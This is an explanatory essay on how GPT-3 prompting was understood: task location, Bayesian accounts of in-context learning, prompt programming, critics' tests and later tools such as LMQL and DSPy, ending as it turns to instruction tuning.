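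Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, concluded that GPT-3 had learned to translate in training and that the examples mainly showed it which task to do. They called this task location. On this view, a model has already learned many tasks by the end of training, and the prompt picks one of them. They wrote that GPT-3 is "often not actually learning the task" from the examples, which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes does.

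If they are right, a prompt that identifies the task as well as examples do should work just as well. They therefore tried to match OpenAI's few-shot prompts using prompts with no examples.

### The French-to-English test

They scored the translations with BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases shared with a human translation. A correct translation in different words therefore loses points, and an answer in French scores close to zero.

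In their zero-shot prompt, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI asked "What is the English translation of" a French sentence. In the prompts with examples, they instead put an equals sign between each French sentence and its translation. Some of the gain from adding the first example may therefore have come from the change in format.

Reynolds and McDonell tried two prompts of their own. The first was the label "French:" followed by the sentence to translate, then the label "English:" on the next line. The second was a short narrative in which a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They ran these and OpenAI's formats on Babbage and Curie, two models that OpenAI offered as an online service. They assumed Babbage had 6.7 billion parameters and Curie had 13 billion.

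| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's formats, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's formats, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's formats, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: / English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French: / English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French: / English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt with only the two labels and no examples scored more than 5 points higher than OpenAI's format with ten examples. Adding ten examples to the labels raised the score by 0.1. If the examples had been teaching Curie French, leaving them out should have lowered the score by more than that.

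Adding a single example to the bare prompt lowered Curie's score from 33.3 to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model was treating the content of the example as relevant to the next sentence, as if the two belonged to one story. The example was a good translation, but it made it less clear what kind of text this was.

The test has several weaknesses. It covers only one task in one direction, because of limits on budget and time. Reynolds and McDonell say that simple format changes also improved many of OpenAI's other poor zero-shot prompts, especially for question answering, but they give no scores. On Babbage, the bare prompt scored 23.5, below the ten-shot prompt's 25.1, though the masterful translator prompt scored higher than both.

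A more serious problem is that OpenAI's published score for its 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples was 38.3, about 5 points above anything Reynolds and McDonell got from Curie. They couldn't rerun the 64-shot prompt because of restrictions on the online service. Their rerun with one example scored 24.1, far below the published 31.4, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the service or had used settings that the paper didn't mention. So the ten-shot score that the bare prompt beat may be lower than what OpenAI's format could achieve.

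They also seem to have guessed the model sizes wrong. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, ran OpenAI's online models on several benchmarks and compared the results with those in the GPT-3 paper. Curie's results were close to those of the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and Babbage's to those of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. In the OpenAI forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a user quotes an OpenAI page that gives nearly the same sizes. Curie's 33.3 would then need to be compared with the published scores of 31.6 with one example and 36.4 with 64. That narrows the gap to about 3 points, but it doesn't affect the comparisons among prompts that Reynolds and McDonell ran themselves.

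An average BLEU score also combines poor translations with outputs that aren't translations. When OpenAI's zero-shot prompt failed, the model often hadn't tried to translate. It wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores like those on a worksheet for students to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that without these "catastrophic" failures, the scores with 0 and 64 examples would be much closer and perhaps equal. They recommended that benchmarks report results both with and without such failures, but they did not do the analysis themselves. It would have been a sharper test than the one they ran, because a gap that remained among genuine attempts would mean that examples also improve the translations, if only by showing the style of the reference translations.

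### Description, demonstration and proxy

If a prompt serves to identify a task, examples are only one way to do it. Reynolds and McDonell describe three.

The most direct way to specify a task is to name or describe it, with a word like "translate" or a longer request, such as to rephrase a paragraph for a seven-year-old. The labels "French:" and "English:" also count, since they make the task plain from context. The description doesn't explain how to do the task, and it is useless if the model can't already do it. But a phrase as short as "translate French to English" covers every French sentence, which no list of example pairs could.

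Demonstration suits tasks that are hard to describe, such as those that need an unusual format. They think it works because ordinary text is full of repeated patterns in which only the details vary. But the model reads a prompt as one continuous text and may not treat the examples as separate cases, which seems to have been the problem with the single translation. They suggest using more examples or adding text that makes clear the examples are independent.

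The third way is to use a proxy, a familiar character or situation that stands for several requirements at once. Suppose a user wants GPT-3 to discuss a subject thoroughly, explain it simply and point out the user's mistakes. A prompt that lists these demands might produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps correcting the other with growing exasperation. Reynolds and McDonell recommend writing the conversation as one between a teacher and a student, because readers already expect teachers to do these things. Similarly, a user with a moral question could have Gandhi or Ayn Rand answer it instead of spelling out the criteria for a good answer. The proxy also brings traits the user may not want, such as the figure's biases.

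They base this advice on their experience with GPT-3 and did not compare the three methods experimentally. Only the masterful translator, which is partly a proxy, was part of the translation test.

### Ruling out the wrong continuations

A person who reads "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence will normally translate it. A base model like GPT-3 may instead continue with another French sentence, since the passage to be translated might well have more than one. Reynolds and McDonell found that this was the most common failure with this prompt.

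Their rule is that a prompt should fit the continuation the user wants and be inconsistent with the ones they don't. A line break after the French sentence helps, but the French passage might continue on the next line. Asking for a translation of "this French sentence" helps more, as does putting the sentence in quotation marks, although the passage could contain quoted dialogue. The label "English:" is better still because hardly any sensible text would continue it in French.

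The same rule gives a reason for using many examples. A single French sentence with its translation sets a weak pattern that leaves other continuations plausible, but after ten such pairs, anything except another translation would break the pattern. This fits the bare prompt's scores on Curie, which fell with one example and recovered with ten.

### Task location as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) stated the idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that each training document has a latent concept, a hidden property that shapes the whole text. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers early on that a text is a biography will predict the rest better. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and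 "Marie Curie was", a model that infers the same concept will predict "Polish".

For a finite list of concepts c, the prediction is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt)

where Σ means adding up over all the concepts. (Xie and colleagues use an integral, so that concepts can also vary continuously.) Each concept makes its own prediction, and the model weights it by how probable the concept is given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

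p(c | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | c) × p(c)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, the probability of the concept before the model has seen the prompt. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that a document with that concept would contain this text.

If a French sentence has only two possible tasks, "continue in French" with a prior of 0.9 and "translate" with a prior of 0.1, the odds on "translate" are 1 to 9. If each demonstration is three times as likely under "translate" as under "continue in French", each one multiplies those odds by 3.

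| Demonstrations | Odds, "translate" to "continue in French" | Probability of "translate" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 3 : 9 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 9 : 9 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 27 : 9 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 81 : 9 | 0.90 |

Suppose also that the model translates correctly 80% of the time when it translates, and never when it continues in French. Its accuracy then rises from 8% with no demonstrations to 72% with four. The model's command of French doesn't change, though the rise would look like learning on a graph. A phrase 81 times more likely under "translate" than under "continue in French" would have had the same effect as the four demonstrations.

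The example treats each demonstration as a separate piece of evidence, which real prompts don't quite allow. Biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a list of examples is an improbable text under every concept, and the joins add noise. Xie and colleagues prove that inference can succeed anyway, under this condition:

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

Each KL term measures how well, on average, one of the k tokens in an example distinguishes the right concept from a rival. The two terms on the right bound the error from the unusual way each example begins and from the separators between examples. If the condition holds for every rival, the model's predictions approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because all their tokens count as evidence, including those in the inputs.

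The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that documents come from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random through a series of hidden states and emits a token from each. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. Real text is far more complicated. The proof also assumes that the language model matches the distribution of its training text exactly. Finally, the prompt's concept must be one that also generated training documents, so the proof assumes that the task is already familiar to the model.

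To see whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Both became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. Transformers trained on text from only one concept gained nothing from examples, which supports the idea that those trained on five concepts had been inferring which one applied.

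In one version of the experiment, with twelve concepts, a few examples lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level before further examples raised it again. The researchers suspect that the prompt's unnatural structure is distracting at first. The bare French prompt had produced the same dip, so the theory accounts for an effect that is hard to explain if examples are simply training data.

The theory assumes that a model fits its training text perfectly, so it cannot explain some other results. For example, a 16-layer transformer predicted the artificial text no better than a 12-layer one but got 85% of the in-context answers right, compared with 81%.

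Later researchers loosened the assumptions. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an analysis that bounds the error by log(N)/τ for a mixture of N transformers and a context of length τ. The logarithm is encouraging for task location because a very large set of possible tasks needs only a moderately longer prompt. Similarly, in the worked example, if a million tasks were equally likely and each demonstration favored the right task over each rival by a factor of 3, 13 demonstrations would make the right task more probable than all the others combined.

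### Tasks that were not in the training text

Xie and colleagues also tested their transformers on prompts from five new concepts, and in-context learning failed. The theory predicts this failure, but it does not easily explain how GPT-3 managed at least some tasks that its training text is unlikely to have contained. A Stanford AI Lab blog post defending the Bayesian account describes an experiment by Frieda Rong in which GPT-3 had to label sports as animals, vegetables as sports, and so on, a scheme that a web page is unlikely to teach. GPT-3 did so almost perfectly, and the pairing of inputs with labels in the examples mattered.

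The post replies that a concept may combine several parts. A model could have learned about categories from some documents and about swapping or permuting labels from others, and Bayesian inference could then select a combination that no document contained. It acknowledges that explaining unseen tasks needs more work.

This reply seems right, but it makes the view harder to test, because almost any new task is a combination of familiar operations if the operations are small enough. It also blurs the difference between recognizing a known task and learning a new one. Garg and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions and found that they could handle functions that had not occurred in training. One could say that the transformers learned each function from the prompt, or that they located it in an infinite family of linear functions. When the weights and noise are normally distributed,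 the Bayesian prediction is the same as that of ridge regression, so the two descriptions can agree on every output.

GPT-3's failure to reverse words is easier for task location to accommodate, since examples can't select an operation that the model doesn't have.

The post also cites Razeghi and colleagues, who found that GPT-J did better on arithmetic problems whose numbers were more common in its training text. This shows how much performance depends on training, but it doesn't quite show that the examples only pick out a task the model already knows, because a model that learned the task from its prompt might also do worse with numbers it had rarely seen.

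Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, define more precisely what the Bayesian account allows outside the training distribution. A task absent from training has a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise it. If "translate" had started at 0 in the worked example, it would still be at 0 after a million demonstrations.

An unfamiliar instruction is less of an obstacle if the task is familiar. A speaker of Indian English may write "please revert" to mean "please reply", while in a model's coding data "revert" usually means "undo". Strictly, an instruction that never accompanied the intended task in training also has a probability of zero under that task. Tong and colleagues avoid this by giving it a finite score, which they get by extending the scores of familiar instructions along a path through the space of vectors that represent the tokens. The instruction then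 counts against the right task by a fixed amount, while the evidence for that task grows with each example. If the instruction favours the wrong task by a factor of 81 and each example favours the right one by a factor of 3, four examples cancel the instruction's effect.

For N examples, their bound on the model's error is

β e^(−αN) + ε

where α reflects how much evidence each example gives against the closest rival, β collects the fixed costs, and ε is the gap between the actual model and the ideal predictor. More examples shrink only the first term. If every example comes with a different strange instruction, the costs can grow as fast as the evidence, and the bound may not hold. The finite score is also an assumption, since nothing in the training distribution determines what it should be.

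The size of α depends on the choice of examples. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so they don't show whether the answer for the United States should be Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney" fits only the second task. In a test where a model had to name a sport for each country, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, reached 60% accuracy with eight examples of distinctive national sports and 20% with eight examples that were more ambiguous. Any learner would benefit from clearer examples, though, so this result isn't evidence for location over learning.

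Tong and colleagues consider how a model could handle a task missing from its training by combining familiar ones. If a plan breaks the new task into familiar steps, the model can identify and carry out each step separately, without needing a prior for the whole task. The errors of the steps add up, so one unfamiliar step can spoil the result. The team tested this on seven-digit addition with a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned on six-digit addition. One plan used only operations on which they had trained the model further. Another required seven-digit additions along the way, and the model did worse with that plan than when it answered directly.

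The researchers supplied these plans, and their theory does not cover how a model would find one. In the experiment with sports and animals, the prompt contained only inputs and answers, so if GPT-3 combined familiar operations to produce its labels, it had to work out which ones from those examples.

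## The view that prompts are programs written in ordinary language

If a prompt picks out something a model can already do, someone still has to find the right prompt. In June 2020 OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3 through a test version of its online service. The service didn't yet offer fine-tuning, so users could change only the text they sent and a few settings. They looked for good prompts by trial and error and, as Reynolds and McDonell observe, shared what they learned mostly on blogs and social media.

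Reynolds and McDonell considered Gwern Branwen's account the most comprehensive. Branwen, a writer who had already fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce poetry, called the practice prompt programming and argued that it was a new way of programming computers. His experiments date from June 2020, but he kept revising the web page that described them, and parts of his argument respond to work from 2021.

### Descriptions instead of procedures or data

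Branwen argued that a programmer writing ordinary software has to work out exactly how to do a task, a deep learning developer has to supply data that contains the right answers, and a GPT-3 user has to describe the result, and sometimes only has to ask for it. To sort film reviews, for example, the programmer would write rules about words like "dull" and "moving", the developer would collect thousands of labelled reviews, and the GPT-3 user would write a sentence or two above each review.

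Branwen had fine-tuned GPT-2 to give it knowledge it lacked and to keep it to one kind of text. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 might write a few lines of a poem and then switch to a news article. GPT-3 had much more knowledge and was much less likely to switch like this. In mid-June 2020, Branwen was already wondering whether anyone needed to fine-tune such a model, though he had no doubt that fine-tuning would still improve it.

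His evidence was mostly his own reading of the models' poems. He read 50 to 100 poems from the largest GPT-2 model to find one worth keeping, compared with about five from GPT-3. These counts leave out the time he spent getting the GPT-3 prompt right, and he was the only judge.

Branwen drew on both the learning and task-location accounts. He wrote that GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt, but also that it has probably already learned whatever a user would fine-tune it on. In one passage he compared the fixed weights to a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into something a machine can run, and the temporary activations to the resulting program. This comparison fits either account because prompt programming is mainly a claim about the user's job, which is to write a prompt, look at the output and revise the prompt.

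### Techniques for steering a text predictor

Branwen suggested that users imagine a person had already written the text they wanted, and ask how it would begin. When he wanted literary parodies, GPT-3 would often start one and then drift into one-line reviews of famous novels, or into fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. He solved this by writing the first two or three sentences of a parody himself, after which GPT-3 finished it and produced dozens more. Those opening sentences rule out a review, much as the label "English:" rules out more French.

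A direct request could fail because too many kinds of text could follow it. Branwen warned that a request to summarise a Harry Potter novel in the style of Hemingway might produce a dozen profane reviews of twentieth-century literature. Describing a familiar situation narrows the likely continuations. To get a simple summary, users put "My second grader asked me what this passage means:" before the passage. A parent who writes that online will probably go on to explain the passage in words a seven-year-old can follow. The situation implies a summary, a reading level and a tone, so the user doesn't have to specify them.

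Branwen also advised users to leave out irrelevant details. People seldom mention things for no reason, and if a story mentions a gun on the wall, the gun will probably matter later. A model that has learned to predict stories therefore tends to use whatever the prompt mentions, including details the user included by accident.

The settings affected the output too. The network gives each possible token a score z, and the service turns the scores into probabilities:

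pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ / τ)

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 0 the service always picks the likeliest token. Branwen used high temperatures for fiction and low ones for questions with a single right answer, since a high temperature regularly selects tokens that the model considers unlikely.

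Users could also inspect the token probabilities to debug a prompt. If GPT-3 gave a wrong answer but had assigned the right one a probability of 45%, a small change to the prompt might be enough. If the right answer had a probability near zero, the problem was more serious. Branwen tried this on parity, the task of saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. The two answers stayed at almost exactly 50% each however many examples he added, so the examples had neither taught GPT-3 the task nor located it.

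Another technique was to have the model write out the steps of a problem. GPT-3 makes one pass through a fixed number of layers for each token, so if it must answer a question with its next token, it has only one pass to calculate the answer. If it writes intermediate results first, later passes can use them. Reynolds and McDonell credit Zachary Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid with early demonstrations, in which a person led GPT-3 through a mathematics problem in dialogue. KaryoKleptid did this in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3.

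### Four introductions to the same story

Arram Sabeti, another early user, varied a single line of a prompt in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020). He invented an author and a title, "They Come From The Earth", and changed only the line above them. One version introduced "an award winning short story", another "a short story", and a third read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". He expected a fourth to produce the worst writing. He published five stories for each version without picking the best, after discarding four outputs that weren't stories, such as a copyright notice.

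In one "award winning" story, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In a story from the fourth prompt, children find something strange in the ground and run home to tell their parents, who call some scientists. Sabeti concluded that quality had fallen in the order he expected. But he knew which prompt each story came from, and there are exceptions, such as a story from the fourth prompt about a hunter with a can of beans, which is no clumsier than some of the "award winning" ones. We can't tell how large the effect is from twenty stories and one judge.

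GPT-3 was trained to predict both good and bad writing, so a prompt that suggests a careless author should make careless prose more likely. With a base model, a user who wants good work has to specify that in the prompt.

### Metaprompts

Writing a new prompt for every task takes time, so Reynolds and McDonell proposed letting the model write part of the prompt. Their metaprompts are general text that becomes a specific prompt when a user adds a question. A metaprompt can be as short as "This problem asks us to", after which the model is likely to restate the problem.

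Another metaprompt was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." With this added to a question that defined f(x) as x times x and asked for f(f(3)), GPT-3 correctly worked out that f(3) is 9 but gave 27 as the final answer instead of 9 × 9 = 81. The metaprompt got GPT-3 to write out steps but couldn't ensure that they were right.

Longer metaprompts were templates with blanks. In one, a machine called the Expert Generator finds the person best qualified to answer a question. GPT-3 fills in a description of the expert and a name, and the question is then put to that person. This automates specifying a task by proxy, since the model chooses the proxy. It doesn't always choose well. GPT-3 named Elon Musk as the expert on how to align artificial general intelligence with human interests, after writing that the expert must have thought a lot about the problem.

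Reynolds and McDonell warned that a model shouldn't state its answer before its reasoning, because whatever it writes afterwards can only rationalise the answer. They used phrases like "Let's consider each of these answer choices" to delay the answer. A program that collects the answers then has to detect when the reasoning has ended, so after every token they calculated the probability that the next words would be "Thus, the correct answer is". When that probability peaked, they inserted the phrase and had GPT-3 complete it.

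Reynolds and McDonell gave examples of metaprompts but no benchmark scores for them. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly improved a later model's accuracy on arithmetic problems.

### What a failed prompt can show

In July 2020 the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 a series of questions, some of them nonsense. When he asked how to "sporgle a morgle", it replied that one uses a sporgle. The sample questions in his prompt were all sensible and had straightforward answers, so a straightforward answer to every question fit the pattern. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then tried a prompt whose introduction and examples showed that nonsense questions should get the reply "yo be real". GPT-3 gave that reply to nonsense questions and still answered ordinary ones.

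Branwen drew a general principle from cases like this: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". It echoes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A model that produces one good output can do the task, but a bad output shows only that the prompt failed with those settings. Sabeti made much the same point. Branwen compared careless critics to a psychologist who gives an IQ test to an uncooperative child and reports the score as if it were meaningful.

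Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, rejected this line of defence in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. OpenAI hadn't given them access to the model, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts for them. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer has stained suit trousers and a clean, stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court.

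The two sides have similar explanations for these failures. The MIT Technology Review article says that GPT-3 wrote about death because phrases about death often follow a build-up like this one. The prompts were misleading by Branwen's rule about irrelevant details. A story that mentions an odd ingredient and a failed sniff test is probably about poison, and two sentences praising a bathing suit suggest that someone will wear it.

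Marcus and Davis argue that an intelligent system would consider whether the two juices are safe to mix, whatever the story sounds like, and that GPT-3 has learned only how words go together. A defender of GPT-3 can answer that the prompt specified a story and GPT-3 continued it as one.

Marcus and Davis anticipated that reply and tested a reworded prompt. In it, they explained that some of the actions to follow had serious consequences and others were fine, and then offered two answers, a dangerous mixture or a safe one. GPT-3 answered that the mixture was safe. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer.

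Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published all 157 tests that Summers-Stay ran. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these totals essentially meaningless. They had chosen difficult prompts, tried them first on the game AI Dungeon and kept only those that it handled poorly, yet GPT-3 succeeded in nearly half of the tests. AI Dungeon was a poor substitute for the model because it added hidden text and filters.

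In the full list, the results also depended heavily on the temperature setting. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7. For the first 22 prompts that he ran both ways, Marcus and Davis recorded 14 successes at 0 and only 2 at 0.7. Some of their verdicts are debatable, but a few odd ones can't account for such a large gap. In one test, for example, a diner who has no spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses, and GPT-3 has the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis counted this as a failure because nobody in a restaurant does that.

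At least two of the six prompts that the magazine printed as failures succeeded at the other temperature. In one, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. At temperature 0, GPT-3 had someone saw the door in half, but at 0.7 it had someone take the table apart. In the other, a guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette. At 0.7, GPT-3 digressed into the history of a cremation association, but at 0 the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. The article linked to the full list but printed only the failures. These two cases support Branwen's principle, because a single continuation from each prompt would have given the wrong idea of what GPT-3 could do.

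Claims of inability can still be tested under the principle, because a single working prompt would refute the claim that no prompt will get GPT-3 to do a task. The optimistic claim that some prompt would work is the one nobody can refute, since there is always another prompt to try.

The optimistic claim becomes less plausible as skilled people try more prompts and fail. Token probabilities can also show that a model isn't close to the right answer, as they did for parity. Reversing words is another good candidate for a real inability, since no size of GPT-3 managed it even with 100 examples. Branwen himself would consider that a language model couldn't do something only after ruling out four common problems: a context window that was too short, a bad prompt, tokens that hide the spelling of words, and random sampling.

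One success also doesn't always prove that the model has the knowledge. If a model is guessing between two possible answers and its guesses are independent, ten different prompts have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one right answer. The reworded juice prompt offered two answers, and the MIT Technology Review article doesn't report whether GPT-3 would have called bleach dangerous in the same format. A prompt is convincing evidence only if it works on questions that its author didn't use to find it.

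The practical objection remains even with better testing. Someone who doesn't already know that grape juice is harmless has no way to choose between a prompt that leads GPT-3 to output "dead" and one that leads it to output "safe", so they can't tell when to stop revising. Branwen's principle is about what a model can do with the best prompt anyone finds, but someone who relies on the model needs to know what it will do with an ordinary prompt.

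### Retesting the Word-in-Context failure

WiC is a useful test of the principle because Brown and colleagues tried several prompts on it and GPT-3 still did no better than guessing. Branwen claims on his page that better prompts can raise the score above 70%, though the claim is undated.

A run on the original GPT-3 from 1 August 2020 came close. A script divided each question into three requests. Two presented the sentences as remarks by someone called Tom and had GPT-3 fill in what he meant by the word. The third presented the two meanings and asked whether Tom and Jerry were "basically saying the same thing". GPT-3 got 442 of 638 questions right (69.3%), scoring 71.6% on nouns and 65.4% on verbs.

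Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, repeated the test on four OpenAI models, starting with the original GPT-3, which OpenAI called davinci. Each prompt contained ten examples and had the model write out both meanings before answering. He presented the same material as plain text, as JSON (a standard format for structured data) and as computer code. The scores are percentages.

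| Model | Plain text | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (original GPT-3) | 60 | 57 | 55 |
| text-davinci-001 | 61 | 58 | 52 |
| text-davinci-002 | 39 | 63 | 65 |
| text-davinci-003 | 68 | 69 | 67 |

On 638 questions, guessing would usually score within 4 points of 50%, so the original model's 60% and 69.3% are both clearly better than chance. The later models could have seen the questions in training, as Brockman warns. Branwen's figure was a little higher than these results support, but he was right that the failure was partly due to the prompts. GPT-3 had some ability to tell word senses apart that the earlier prompts hadn't brought out.

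That doesn't rule out a weakness in the model itself. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was bad at comparing two passages, and the successful prompts made the comparison easier by first reducing each passage to a short definition. The 69.3% also only roughly matches the 69.6% that the much smaller BERT-Large reached after fine-tuning, and the two figures come from different sets of questions.

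### How far the analogy goes

A prompt resembles a program in that changing the text changes what the same machine does. Users can combine instructions, leave blanks for variable inputs and test one change at a time. The August 2020 script called GPT-3 three times, as a program calls a function, and passed the earlier results to the last call.

But a programming language has a fixed semantics, a set of rules that determine what each statement does, so a programmer who knows them can work out the result of a short program by reading it. No such rules determine what the words "award winning" will do to a story, and the only way to find out is to run the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell thought an exact theory of prompting would be about as hard to write down as the physics of the observable world, because it would have to cover everything that influences what people write. They were still optimistic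 about the practice, since people spend their lives learning how others respond to language.

That intuition doesn't help with changes that would mean nothing to a human reader. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that reordering the examples in a sentiment prompt could move GPT-3's accuracy from 54% to 93%. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the output largely repeatable, but a user still can't predict it by reading the prompt. A bad prompt usually still produces fluent text, so its errors are harder to notice than those in ordinary code, which often stops with an error message.

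Prompts don't transfer reliably between models either. In Brockman's test, the plain-text prompt fell from 61% on one model to 39% on its successor, while the code prompt rose from 52% to 65%. Guessing would rarely score as low as 39%, so something about the plain-text format must have led the newer model to wrong answers. If prompts are programs, a new model can interpret the language they are written in differently.

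Branwen thought prompting depended more than regular programming does on a feel for how the machine behaves, and he didn't claim that the two were closely alike. He compared prompting to teaching tricks to a superintelligent cat, which may perform perfectly one moment and ignore the request the next.

### From prompts to Software 3.0

Some researchers responded by putting actual code around the prompt. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) introduced LMQL, a language that combines prompts with Python-style scripts and rules about what the model may write. In one of its examples, the expert template, someone using an ordinary online service had to ask for the expert's name, copy it into the rest of the template and send the text back. In LMQL, the author writes [EXPERT] where the model should supply the name and {EXPERT} where the program should repeat it.

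LMQL can also restrict what goes into a blank, for example by limiting an answer to three words. Without such a limit, GPT-2's suggestions for who could best answer a question about the circumference of the earth included "a physicist", "a man named David" and a rambling remark about geophysics books. As the model writes, LMQL sets the probability of every token that would break the limit to zero, then rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If the only permitted answers are "positive" and "negative", with original probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, these become 0.67 and 0.33. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that LMQL kept accuracy the same or raised it slightly on several tasks, while cutting the cost of using paid services by 26% to 85%.

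LMQL's guarantees cover only the form of the answer. A three-word limit excludes "a man named David" but allows "David". LMQL gives the surrounding script a fixed semantics, but the prompt itself remains as unpredictable as before. The same LMQL program can run on different models, but its wording may not work equally well on all of them.

DSPy, which Omar Khattab and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, automates the wording of prompts. The programmer declares the inputs and outputs, such as a question and an answer, and provides some examples and a way to score the results. An optimiser then tests different prompts and keeps the one with the best score. For a new model, the programmer can run the optimiser again rather than rewrite the prompt by hand. This deals with poor transfer between models, but it again requires examples and a scoring rule, which people used to specify tasks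 before GPT-3. DSPy usually needs far fewer examples than fine-tuning did.

In a talk in June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, called ordinary code Software 1.0, the weights of neural networks Software 2.0 and prompts Software 3.0, with English as the new programming language. This closely resembles Branwen's division between procedures, data and descriptions. By then, however, developers were training models further to follow instructions, so a user could ask for a simple summary without inventing a second grader. Karpathy also stressed that the models still made strange mistakes and that people needed to check their work.

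Programmers now handle some prompts much like source code. Those who work with AI coding agents often keep a file of plain-English instructions alongside the code, track changes to it, and rerun a set of test cases when they change the instructions or the model. They need the tests because they can't know what a model will do with the instructions just by reading them.

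## The view that following instructions has to be trained into the model

A language model can continue a request without carrying it out. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead wrote three more requests, the first for a story about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods. Those requests would be a good continuation if the prompt were part of a page of writing exercises.

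Early users got round this problem by writing prompts about imaginary second graders and masterful translators. On another view, such prompts shouldn't have been necessary, because developers can train a model to do what people ask. Brown and colleagues themselves noted that their method has to force each task into a prediction problem, although a useful system such as a virtual assistant might be better thought of as acting towards goals. One remedy they suggested was to learn the training objective from people.

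### What web text specifies

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) treats web text as a dataset in which each stretch of text is labelled with the word that came next. The dataset therefore specifies that a model should write what people happened to post, including their prejudices and factual errors. Kenton and colleagues call this misspecification, a gap between what a designer intended and what they implemented. Even a model that predicts its training text perfectly can have this fault.

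They also doubted that prompts could reliably fix it. Cammarata had found that examples in the prompt could get GPT-3 to handle some nonsense questions properly, but they pointed out that GPT-3 still gave nonsense answers to many others.

### A prompt that produced an assistant

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tested how far a prompt alone could make a model helpful, honest and harmless. They wanted the model to attempt the task, give accurate information with suitable uncertainty, and avoid offensive or dangerous output. Before the user's message, they placed 14 fictional conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. This prompt was 4,600 words long, more than three times the length of GPT-3's context window, but their models could read 8,192 tokens. Two of the researchers had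 written it without much planning, before the team had any tests to tune it for.

The team then wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse response, and checked which response the models favoured. The prompt raised accuracy, especially in larger models. Harmlessness scores also rose, although the assistant in the prompt's 14 conversations never refuses a dangerous request. The models seem to have inferred a kind of character from the conversations and filled in its other traits, much as Reynolds and McDonell expected mentioning a teacher or Gandhi in a prompt to evoke a set of traits.

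Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones. The prompt reduced toxicity at the larger sizes, especially when the text they were continuing was toxic. With the prompt, small models wrote worse computer code, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. The prompt also slightly reduced accuracy on LAMBADA at every size.

Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have serious limits. A prompted model may only imitate the honest-sounding people in its training text. For example, it may offer to book a flight, as a human assistant truthfully could, when it has no way to do so. An honest model would have to describe its own abilities, which the people who wrote its training text knew nothing about.

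### Training the effect of a prompt into the weights

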